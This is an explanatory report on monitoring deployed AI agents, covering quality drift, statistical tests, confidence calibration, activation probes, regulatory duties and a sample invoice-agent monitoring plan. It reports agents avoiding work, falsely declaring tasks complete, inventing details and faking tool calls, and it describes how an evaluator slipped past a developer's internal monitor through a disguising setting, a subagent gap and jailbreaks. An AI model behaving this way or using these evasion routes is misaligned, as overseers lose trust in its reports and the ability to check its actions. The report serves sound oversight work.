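| A script caught the agent avoiding work 173 times after 8 March and never before | The engineer wrote the script in response to this behaviour, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script did not exist |

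The estimate of shorter reasoning is the best supported of these. It is based on the length of the "signature" attached to each block of reasoning. McCanna writes in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that the signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form. In the 7,146 blocks where the reasoning text was also visible, its length correlated closely with the signature's (r = 0.97). Adaptive thinking could have caused such a drop. Cherny named it and the lower effort setting as two February changes that would have affected reasoning depth, though he dated the effort change to 3 March.

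In a later reply, Cherny described a possible fault in adaptive thinking. He had read five transcripts from a user whose sessions were all set to high effort. The agent had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Five transcripts are too few to tell how common this was, and users who switched adaptive thinking off reported mixed results. But the postmortem doesn't mention it, so the three causes it lists may not fully explain the decline.

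### What competency tracking requires

To measure an agent's competence over time, a company needs a fixed set of tasks. For the invoice agent, these could be several hundred past invoices with known correct decisions, including some with missing or contradictory receipts. The company would run the agent on them before each change and at regular intervals. It could also record the agent's stated confidence on each invoice to see whether it drifts.

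The tasks should reproduce the conditions of real work. If invoices often wait overnight for a goods receipt, some of the test invoices should wait too. A test set that used only new sessions would have missed the caching bug, however many tasks it contained.

The company should also record which model and harness produced each result. Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code lists version 2.1.113 on 17 April 2026 and version 2.1.114 on 18 April, so results labelled only "April" could come from many versions. The record should include the system prompt, the effort setting and how earlier reasoning was handled. If the agent delegates work, the record should name the model that did each part. InfoQ reports complaints that Claude Code passed tasks to Haiku, a smaller model, more often than users expected, and that users could see this only in detailed logs.

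Quality can also fall without a change in version number. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* describes an incident in August 2025, when Anthropic updated the software that runs Opus 4.1 and some requests got worse answers for 56.5 hours. A company that ran its tests only after a version change would have missed this, which is a good reason to run some tests every day.

Process measures can reveal a change sooner than success rates because they often change more. If edits were independent, about 60 from each period would usually be enough to detect a rise from 6.2% to 24.2% in the share made to unread files. Edits in the same session tend to be alike, so the company would need more. For invoices, a useful measure would be the share of approvals that follow a successful lookup of both the order and the receipt.

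A shift in a process measure doesn't always mean worse results. For example, a better model may need to read fewer files. The company should treat the shift as a reason to check the results, and should compare the measure on the same tasks so that a new mix of work doesn't cause the shift.

### Detecting a three-point drop

Suppose the old version of an agent completes 80% of its tasks and the new one 77%. If each version gets its own random set of tasks, a small test could easily miss the difference or show the new version doing better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating in advance how many tasks are needed, and uses a three-point difference as its example. The test should detect the drop 80% of the time (its power) and raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed (its significance level).

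For independent samples, the number of tasks per version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power, and the terms in square brackets measure how much each version's results vary by chance. With success rates of 0.80 and 0.77, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,940

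A company that tested 50 tasks a day on each version would need 59 days. With 50 tasks per version in total, it could reliably detect a drop only if success fell from 80% to about 55%.

Pairing reduces the number considerably. The company gives both versions the same tasks and compares the results task by task, so a hard invoice is hard for both and no longer adds to the difference between them. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that the uncertainty then depends on the flip rate, the share of tasks that one version completes and the other fails. If f is the flip rate, the number of tasks is approximately

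n = 7.85 × f / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Flip rate | Tasks needed, each run on both versions |
|---|---|
| 5% | 440 |
| 10% | 870 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 34% | 2,950 |

The last row shows what the company would get if the two versions' results on a task were unrelated, in which case pairing would save nothing.

At a flip rate of 10%, the versions would disagree on about 87 of the 870 tasks. If the new version's true success rate were three points lower, the old version alone would succeed on about 57 of these and the new version alone on about 30. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of at least 57 favoring the old version would be about 0.3%. Kübler and colleagues propose this test, a one-sided form of McNemar's test from 1947. On large sets of questions, they could attribute drops as small as 0.3% to a real decline.

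The 10% flip rate is typical of their experiments, which compare a model with a compressed or otherwise optimised version of itself. Agents probably flip more often, because one random choice early in a long task can change everything after it. Averaging several runs of each task reduces this noise. It can help a lot because, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does.

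Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing tasks that are unlikely to flip, since they add work but hardly any information. On one large set of exam questions, this cut the work by almost half and kept most of the flips. The advice suits small changes to the model's arithmetic better than changes to a harness. A bug may break tasks that the agent has always completed, so a company should keep some of them in its set.

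False alarms add up over daily tests, as they do over the steps of a task. The company could use a stricter significance level or repeat the test with new runs before it acts on an alarm.

### Gradual rollout and review of real work

Fixed tasks can't cover everything customers will ask for, so a company should first give a new version only a small, random share of real work. If an agent handles 10,000 invoices a day and the new version gets 5% of them, a fault affects 500 invoices a day instead of all 10,000. The company should also introduce one change at a time where it can. Anthropic would have found it easier to judge the length limit if it had not introduced a new model on the same day.

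In a rollout, each real invoice goes to only one version, so the results are not paired. But the old version handles 19 times as many invoices, so its success rate is known much more precisely, and only about 1,620 results from the new version are needed to detect the three-point drop. Collecting them would take a little over three days. This works only if software can check every result, but many results need a person's judgement.

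Automated checks can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. In a smaller check for the opposite error, the tests had rejected valid work on only 1 of 27 problems. A rising pass rate could therefore include work that a company's own staff would not accept.

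The company should therefore have people review a random sample of finished work, ideally without knowing which version produced it. Complaints are a poor substitute because they come mostly from users who notice a fault. InfoQ quotes a user who points out that a drop in quality is obvious when a person works with the agent, but may go unnoticed until several tasks later in an automated process.

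A weekly sample of 100 invoices would measure an 80% success rate only to within about eight points either way, so it can't detect a three-point drop by itself. Its main use is to find kinds of error that the fixed tasks don't include. If a reviewer found that the agent had forgotten a supplier's special terms after an overnight wait, the company could add that invoice, including the wait, to the tasks it runs before every change.

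## Whether an agent's confidence matches its results

Reviewers can check only a sample of an agent's work, so a company whose agent processes invoices may use the agent's stated confidence to choose which ones a person reviews. Suppose the company pays without review whenever the agent states 90% confidence. It can plan for one wrong payment in ten if the agent is right on 90% of those invoices, but if the agent is right on only 75%, there will be two and a half times as many wrong payments. The rule's reliability therefore depends on the agent's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

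### Two months of the same agent

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, include two standard formulas among their twelve measures of how dependable an agent is. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts tasks into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

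Here N is the number of tasks and n_b the number in group b. The Brier score works task by task:

Brier score = (1 / N) Σ (c − y)²

Here, c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the agent was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower values are better for both metrics. Confident mistakes increase the Brier score the most. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer adds 0.81 to the sum, compared with 0.01 for a right one.

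Suppose an agent does 300 tasks a month:

| | Month one | Month two |
|---|---|---|
| Right when it states 90% | 164 of 200 (82%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Right when it states 70% | 61 of 100 (61%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Accuracy | 75% | 70% |
| ECE | 0.083 | 0.133 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.223 |

For month one, the calculations are:

ECE = (200/300) × 0.08 + (100/300) × 0.09 = 0.083

Brier score = (164 × 0.01 + 36 × 0.81 + 61 × 0.09 + 39 × 0.49) / 300 = 0.185

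The operator can use accuracy to calculate the amount of rework, which rose from 75 wrong results to 90. ECE measures the average gap between stated confidence and results, which grew from about 8 points to 13. It doesn't show whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident, though in this example the agent is overconfident in both groups.

An agent that stated 75% confidence on every task and succeeded on 75% of them would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone choose which tasks to review. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures. AUROC measures discrimination, and in the example it falls from 0.62 to 0.58, with ties counted as half.

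The Brier score reflects both. The operator can compare it with the score from assuming a 75% chance of success on every task, which would be 0.188 in month one and 0.213 in month two. The agent's stated confidence was barely better than this fixed estimate in month one and worse in month two. Even if the company read "90%" as 75% and "70%" as 60%, the score for month two would fall only to 0.205.

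The drop from 82% to 75% could be due to chance. With 200 tasks a month, a difference at least this large would appear about 9% of the time if nothing had changed. The overconfidence is much clearer, since the 75% is uncertain by only about six points either way. Even a perfectly calibrated agent would have an ECE of about 0.02 on this many tasks, so an operator shouldn't expect zero.

### Confident mistakes on financial questions

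The most serious mistakes for this kind of review are those where the agent seems sure. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested whether activations could help find such mistakes, using three open models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The main benchmark was FinQA, which has about 6,100 questions that financial analysts wrote about extracts from company filings. The model has to find the right figures and calculate something from them, such as a growth rate.

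Wang counted an answer as confident if eight further attempts at the same question all gave the same result. The models did not state their confidence as a percentage. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

To train the probe, Wang took activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, averaged them over the tokens of the written answer, and fitted a linear classifier to predict whether the answer was correct. A program labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference, allowing a 2% difference and equivalent units such as 0.25 and 25%. All questions about one document went into either the training data or the test data, because splitting them between the two raised AUROC by up to 0.03.

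The two comparison signals need no access to activations. The first is the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The second comes from showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is true or false, then using the relative probability of "true" as the score. The table gives AUROC on FinQA.

| Answers and signal | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, best token-probability score | 0.605 | 0.705 | 0.651 |
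| All answers, self-rating | 0.692 | 0.703 | 0.657 |
| All answers, probe | 0.786 | 0.764 | 0.776 |
| Confident answers, best of the other signals | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| Confident answers, probe | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |

The probe's lead is largest among confident answers because the other signals measure much the same thing as the eight repeated attempts. If a model gives the same answer nine times, its output usually indicates certainty whether the answer is right or wrong, so those signals do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Among answers that varied between attempts, the probe led the best single signal by only five or six points on FinQA.

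The probe outperformed the other signals by the most on calculation and sign errors. An example of a calculation error is when revenue grows from $80 million to $100 million and a model divides the increase by 100 instead of 80, reporting 20% growth instead of 25%. The model has read the right figures and may repeat the mistake every time. On these two types of error, the probe's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.81, while a trained combination of the other signals reached at most 0.61.

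Some of the probe's success has little to do with the model's reasoning. In a smaller pilot, a probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights, which can't do any arithmetic, still reached 0.625 by picking up surface features of the text. Llama's 0.701 seems only modestly better. A probe that read the activations before the model wrote anything also reached 0.70 to 0.73 among confident answers, so much of the signal may reflect how hard the question is. Wang did not test a text classifier trained on the same labels, though such a classifier nearly matched the probe in Raghav's experiments on leaked secrets.

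The probe's practical gain is worthwhile but limited. If reviewers could check 20% of Qwen's answers, they would catch 45% of all errors by using the probe to rank answers, compared with 37% using the self-rating and 20% choosing at random. In 1,000 answers with about 301 errors, they would catch 135 with the probe, missing 166, compared with 111 with the self-rating. For Llama, the probe did no better than the combined signals.

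Probes also transferred poorly between FinQA and TAT-QA, another set of questions about financial reports. Training on one and testing on the other lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, and the probe then typically did worse than the signals that need no activations. Even a probe trained on TAT-QA had no clear advantage among confident answers there, as those contained only 44 to 74 errors per model. The study covers single numerical questions and fairly small models, and Wang switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode, so it is weak evidence about a large agent on a long task.

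The probe's score is also not a calibrated probability, because Wang trained it as if right and wrong answers were equally common. Miscalibration can become severe on new data. In *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a probe estimated whether a video model had enough evidence to answer. Its ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. Its accuracy on that benchmark was 14% with the old threshold and 87% with a new one, so the probe still carried useful information, but its scores could no longer be read as probabilities.

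### Agents' predictions of their own success

On long tasks, agents tend to be far too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent, built on the same model as the repairing agent, estimated the chance of success. It could read files but not run tests. The table shows the average estimates. The figures for "before" and "after a search for bugs" are the reported overconfidence plus the actual success rate.

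| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the repair | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted after the repair | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Claude's estimate late in the task looks closest to the truth, but it barely distinguished failures from successes, with an AUROC of 0.52. Confidence fell during both successful and failed repairs, so a company that stopped the agent when its confidence fell would have stopped some repairs that were going to succeed.

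Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence but more than doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on good and bad repairs, so the extra review did not make them better at telling the two apart. Recalibration, which converts each stated confidence into the success rate that goes with it, cut GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. This makes the estimates accurate on average but can't improve how they rank repairs, which is only slightly better than chance at an AUROC of 0.58.

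An agent's stated confidence can predict success better at the end of a task than partway through. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, although only 31% of the runs succeeded, and no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still too high, but stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.85.

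Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. An agent may state 70% confidence in a line of search and abandon it two steps later. In coding tasks, where earlier code changes are harder to abandon, the AUROC halfway through was higher, between 0.66 and 0.78. For research tasks, they recommend restarting when final confidence is low. With the same number of steps, this gave better results than interrupting a run.

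This AUROC of 0.85 may be higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 for reviews of finished software repairs because the agents had different information. The research agents had information about how their searches had gone, whereas Kaddour's reviewers received a finished repair they couldn't test. The tasks and models also differed, so this is only a likely explanation.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that newer ones seemed better calibrated. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved on customer-service tasks but not on general assistant tasks, where some of the latest models did worse. A newer agent's confidence may therefore better predict how many tasks will fail without better identifying which ones.

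Many agents give no confidence percentage and only report that a task is done. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four of six text-based agents declared at least 99% of their runs on deliberately altered websites complete, but 54–85% of those runs had failed. The rate of false success claims varies between models. On the robot tasks in *CodeActionBench* (2026), Astra claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, while two systems using Opus models did so in 34.2% and 26.8% of theirs.

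Overconfidence also leads agents to take on work they should decline. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could solve about half of the tasks. A model that believes it has a 70% chance of success expects to gain 40 cents per contract, so it is reasonable for it to accept, but on average it gains nothing. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the contracts, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. These models are old, but a company would face the same problem with any agent that decides when to ask for help.

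Training can make an agent's stated confidence match its results more closely. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent in ALFWorld, a game of household tasks, for stating confidence that matched the outcome. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent could help a company decide which tasks to delegate, but would be less useful for deciding when to retry.

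### Why calibration is hard to follow in service

A benchmark grades every task immediately, but a company may learn of a wrong payment months later or never. Suppose the company has found only 12 of the 36 mistakes in month one's 90% group by the end of that month. It would count 188 of 200 results (94%) as right and conclude that the agent was underconfident. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) avoids this by calculating ECE for each period only after the outcomes are known. Any correction then starts in the next period, so a poorly calibrated agent goes uncorrected for longer when outcomes arrive late.

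Grading errors also distort measurements of calibration. Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of 50 airline tasks from a customer-service benchmark because earlier research had found errors in them. Calibration looked considerably better on the remaining tasks, since a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent appear overconfident. If reviewers wrongly rejected one in ten correct results, an agent that was right 90% of the time would appear to be right only 81% of the time.

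A change in the mix of tasks can look like a change in the agent. The whole fall in the 90% group could have come from more disputed invoices:

| Invoices on which the agent states 90% | Month one | Month two |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 108 of 120 right (90%) | 45 of 50 right (90%) |
| Disputed | 56 of 80 right (70%) | 105 of 150 right (70%) |
| All | 164 of 200 right (82%) | 150 of 200 right (75%) |

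In this case the agent is as good as before. Its confidence is exactly right for routine invoices but 20 points too high for disputed ones, and the combined figure hides this difference. Agents lower their confidence on harder work, but not enough. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports that the small model Qwen3.5-9B solved 42% of one set of command-line tasks and 22% of a harder set, while its average prediction fell only from about 80% to 63%.

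A model update can change what an agent's "90% confident" means, even if the instructions stay the same. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) gave two versions of Claude Opus the same research papers to rate and told both that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 rated 92% of the papers high enough to accept, while Opus 5.5 rated only 12% that high. The models were rating papers, not their own work, but versions may also differ in how they use a confidence scale.

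A provider can put an updated model behind an existing API name without notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found markedly different behaviour.

Stated confidence can shift within one conversation. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated significantly lower confidence after five turns, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence hardly changed. A company that asks an agent for its confidence at different points in a task may therefore be comparing numbers that mean different things.

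### A routine for checking

The company should ask the agent for its confidence in the same words and at the same point in every task. For the invoice agent, a good point is after it finishes its checks and before it can release a payment. The log should record the confidence number with the type of invoice and the versions of the model and harness.

Reviewers should check a random sample from every confidence group, including invoices the company has already paid. If they check only the low-confidence invoices, the company won't learn how often the agent is wrong when it reports 90% confidence. Estimating a success rate near 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 checked results, and a rate near 70% takes about 320. When outcomes arrive late, reviewers should look up the order and receipt themselves instead of assuming that no complaint means success.

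The company can check risky types of work more often, as long as it corrects for this in the totals. If reviewers check one in 50 routine invoices and one in five disputed ones, each checked routine invoice should count as 50 and each checked disputed invoice as five.

For each type of task, the company can plot measured accuracy against stated confidence. Types with few results may have to share a curve until more arrive. The company can then use the curve to correct the agent's stated confidence, for example by treating "90%" on a disputed invoice as 70% if that is how often such answers have been right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that agents' stated confidence can be used to rank tasks but needs recalibration before being read as a probability.

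The rule for sending work to a person should depend on this measured accuracy and on costs. Suppose a review costs $5 and a wrong payment costs $25 to put right. If a is the measured accuracy, a review that finds every error pays for itself when

(1 − a) × $25 > $5, so a < 80%

To allow for chance, the company could pay without review only if the whole likely range for accuracy lies above 80%. Using month one's results for invoices on which the agent states 90%, the rule gives:

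| Type | Measured accuracy | Likely range | Expected loss without review | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 85–95% | $2.50 | Pay |
| Disputed | 70% | 60–80% | $7.50 | Send to a person |

In month two, paying all 200 of these invoices without review would cost $1,250 in errors, and reviewing all of them would cost $1,000. Reviewing only the 150 disputed ones would cost $875: $750 for the reviews and $125 for five errors among the routine invoices. The random checks would cost extra.

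Averages are a poor guide when one mistake could be very expensive. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A person should therefore review payments above a set amount, however confident the agent is.

The company should recalculate the curves regularly, but frequent checks produce false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) offers a test that limits false alarms however long the monitoring runs. The test can also detect miscalibration that leaves accuracy unchanged, such as when an agent starts to state 95% confidence where it used to state 85% but is right just as often as before.

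After an update, the old curves no longer apply. The company should run both versions on its fixed test tasks and on a set of recent ones, as *RADE* (2026) recommends, and count how many tasks move between payment and review. Someone should look at those tasks, though a change in outcome isn't necessarily a fault. The company should send more of the new version's work to people until that version has enough checked results.

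Running the fixed tasks regularly also helps the company notice unannounced updates. If average confidence on the same invoices jumps from 80% to 90%, the company can investigate before it finds out which of the latest payments were wrong.

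## What a company that deploys agents can see and must record

A company can check an agent's stated confidence, or test the agent on fixed tasks, using only the agent's answers. Access to the model's reasoning and activations depends on where the model runs. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can record everything the model computes, while one that uses a model through a provider's API gets only what the provider returns.

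### Access by type of deployment

The table shows what customers of OpenAI and Anthropic could get in late 2026, compared with a company that hosts its own model.

| | Hosted model, default settings | Hosted model, reasoning summaries on | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actions and tool results | Yes, but some results only on request | Yes, but some results only on request | Yes |
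| Reasoning | Encrypted | Summary | Full text |
| Token probabilities | Mostly no | Mostly no | Yes |
| Activations | No | No | Yes |

The company's own harness runs most of an agent's tools, so the company can log those calls and their results no matter who hosts the model. Tools that run on the provider's servers are an exception. For example, OpenAI returns file search results and code interpreter output only if the customer requests them. If the invoice agent looked up orders with file search, a default log would show that it had searched but not what it had found.

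Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI returns the raw chain of thought. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, customers can request a summary written by a different model. By default, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return an empty field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning. The customer can't read this copy but sends it back with the next call so that the model can continue from it. OpenAI also encrypts the reasoning and provides summaries only on request, in some cases after verifying the customer's organisation.

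A company can't reliably obtain an agent's reasoning by telling the agent to include it in its answer, because several of Anthropic's newer models may refuse. The company can still require the agent to provide facts that software can check, such as the goods receipt's number and quantity.

Monitoring is probably less effective without the full reasoning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites METR tests in which access to the reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%. A summary may recover part of that gain, but it could also omit the failed lookups by shortening "Receipt lookup failed twice, so I will treat the match as complete" to "Compared the totals and approved."

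The amount of reasoning is easier to log. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens in each response, and a Claude response contains no reasoning block when the model skips reasoning. This could be a useful signal, because in the five Claude Code transcripts that Cherny read, the agent invented details on turns without reasoning.

Token probabilities are harder to get. OpenAI's API has an option for them, but a user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that reasoning models don't support it. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got probabilities by turning reasoning off, but the list came back empty when the user also required answers in a fixed format. Customers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, so if the same restriction applies to these models, they provide no probabilities. The loss is modest, because token probabilities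 did little in Wang's tests to identify the mistakes that a model makes consistently.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents a way for customers to get activations or probe scores. Google runs its Gemini probes itself, as a safeguard against misuse. Security is one reason for caution, since Charnock and colleagues warn that attackers who stole an outside evaluator's credentials might copy a model's weights or remove its safety controls, and that the risk may be greatest when the evaluator can access the model's internals. A provider could reduce this risk by running the probe itself and returning one score per step. Attackers could still use that score to search for prompts that evade the probe, so a provider might offer it only to verified customers.

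A company that hosts its own model avoids these restrictions. Anyone who runs OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models can read their full reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers to drop old reasoning from the model's input once the agent has given a final answer, so the harness has to save the reasoning first. To use activations, the company also needs software that exposes them and enough labelled examples to train a probe. If it rents an open-weight model from a hosting firm instead, it gets only what that firm's API returns.

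### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of these difficulties, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers for the survey. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by topic. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but its figures for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216.

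Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The examples in the table apply them to the invoice agent.

| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of invoices it decides correctly |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Timeouts, delays and cost |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether staff accept its verdicts without checking |
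| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws and standards | Whether the company keeps its logs long enough |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether small suppliers wait longer for payment |

The document lists problems and doesn't test any monitoring method. Its literature review ended in June 2025, before most of the agent experiments described here, but several of the problems it lists closely match those experiments.

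Practitioners could not see directly into models, including their reasoning, and each company in the supply chain had only part of the information. They also struggled to detect gradual declines in performance, partly because correct answers to compare against often arrive late or never. Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour as a separate obstacle, since a model may behave differently when it detects monitoring.

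Two other problems have fairly simple partial solutions. Logs are often scattered across systems. The harness, the model provider and the accounting system may each hold part of the invoice agent's record, so the company should attach the same task number to each part. Identifiers for agents also aren't standardised yet. If the agent shares a login with the accounts team, nobody can tell from the accounting system who approved a payment, so the agent should have its own account.

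Some attendees were also unsure what should happen once a monitor finds something unusual. A monitoring plan should therefore name a person and a response for every alarm.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act makes some monitoring a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, points out that validated methods for much of this monitoring don't exist yet. Three articles matter most here:

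| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider of the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and support later monitoring |
| 26 | Deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months; report serious incidents, and report risks and suspend use |
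| 72 | Provider of the system | Have a plan for monitoring the system after release, and collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime |

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

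None of the three articles requires access to activations or to a model's chain of thought. Article 12 refers to "events", so a good trace may be enough, and a company can keep one even if it rents the model. A default log might still not be enough, because it omits tool results.

Invoice matching isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties probably don't apply to the invoice agent. An agent that screens job applicants would usually be covered. If a company builds such an agent on a rented model and puts it into service under its own name, the company is both its provider and its deployer, so all three articles apply.

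### Gaps in developers' own monitoring

Even a company with full access to a model may not monitor all of the model's work. In early 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The exercise piloted what Charnock and colleagues call an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get much the same access as employees.

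The monitoring covered only traffic from Claude Code, so it missed agents that staff ran in other ways. Because of a bug, it also missed every call by a subagent, a helper that an agent starts to do part of its task. Changing one setting made Claude Code traffic look like something else, so it was much less likely to be monitored. When the monitors did run, basic jailbreaks worked reliably against them.

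OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic was unmonitored, but its chain-of-thought monitors didn't run on the cybersecurity evaluations behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A company can therefore monitor nearly all of its traffic by volume and still miss the riskiest work.

Records can also be incomplete or false. METR and Redwood Research examined transcripts from those evaluations and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing because environments had reset or runs had ended early. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked tool calls, so the recorded commands differed from the real ones.

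The Anthropic pilot involved one person and part of one system, and the OpenAI investigation concerned one unusual incident, so neither shows how often monitoring misses activity in general. But some of the causes were ordinary software faults that any company could have. For example, an invoice agent might use a subagent to read a long contract, or an engineer might clear a backlog with a script that bypasses the usual harness.

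A company can look for gaps in its traces by comparing them with a record that the agent doesn't control. If the accounting system shows 1,000 approvals by the agent in a day and the log contains 990 complete traces, ten approvals lack a complete trace. For the same reason, the database should keep its own record of the agent's queries.

An alarm can also get lost before anyone acts on it. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't extensively evaluated the stages of its monitoring in which software summarises flagged activity and people review it. A company can test whether an alarm reaches a reviewer, and how long that takes, by submitting a deliberately faulty invoice from a dummy supplier.

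The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly. Customers could use these reports to learn how well a provider monitors its own agents, but they would still have to find the gaps in their own systems.

### A monitoring plan for one invoice agent

This example covers an agent that handles 1,000 invoices per working day on an externally hosted model, with reasoning summaries switched on. An asterisk marks the rows that would change if the company hosted the model itself.

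| Signal | Source | Frequency | Trigger | Responsible person | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and receipt | Database's own record | Before each payment | Lookup missing, or quantities or prices differ | Accounts supervisor | Block payment and check the invoice |
| Conditions, such as repeated failures | Harness | Every step | Limit based on past runs | Engineer | Let the agent stop and report failure |
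| Output text compared with trace | Second language model | Every night | Agent claims a check that isn't in the trace | Accounts supervisor | Reopen the invoice |
| Reasoning* | Provider's summary and token count | Every approval | Summary mentions a skipped check, or there was no reasoning | Accounts supervisor | Read the whole trace |
| Stated confidence | Agent's answer | Every invoice | Measured accuracy too low for that type of invoice | Accounts manager | Have a person decide |
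| Competency | Fixed set of past invoices | Some daily, all before each change | Statistically clear drop | Engineer | Hold or undo the change |
| Finished work | Random sample | 460 invoices a month | New kind of error | Accounts supervisor | Correct it and add it to the fixed set |
| Model and harness versions* | API responses and harness | Every call | Either one changes | Engineer | Run the whole fixed set |
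| Coverage | Accounting system and traces | Daily | Approval without a complete trace | Engineer | Check the invoice and find the gap |
| Test alarm | Faulty invoice from a dummy supplier | Weekly | No reviewer receives it within a day | Internal auditor | Find out where the alarm was lost |
| Activation probe* | Not available from the hosted model | Every step, if self-hosted | Score above a threshold set on harmless invoices | Engineer | Send the invoice for review |

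The check before payment matters most because it can stop a wrong payment whatever caused it. Ordinary software should run the check outside the agent and read the quantities directly from the database. The check will also stop some correct approvals, such as those where the supplier counts boxes and the warehouse counts single items, but a person can settle these.

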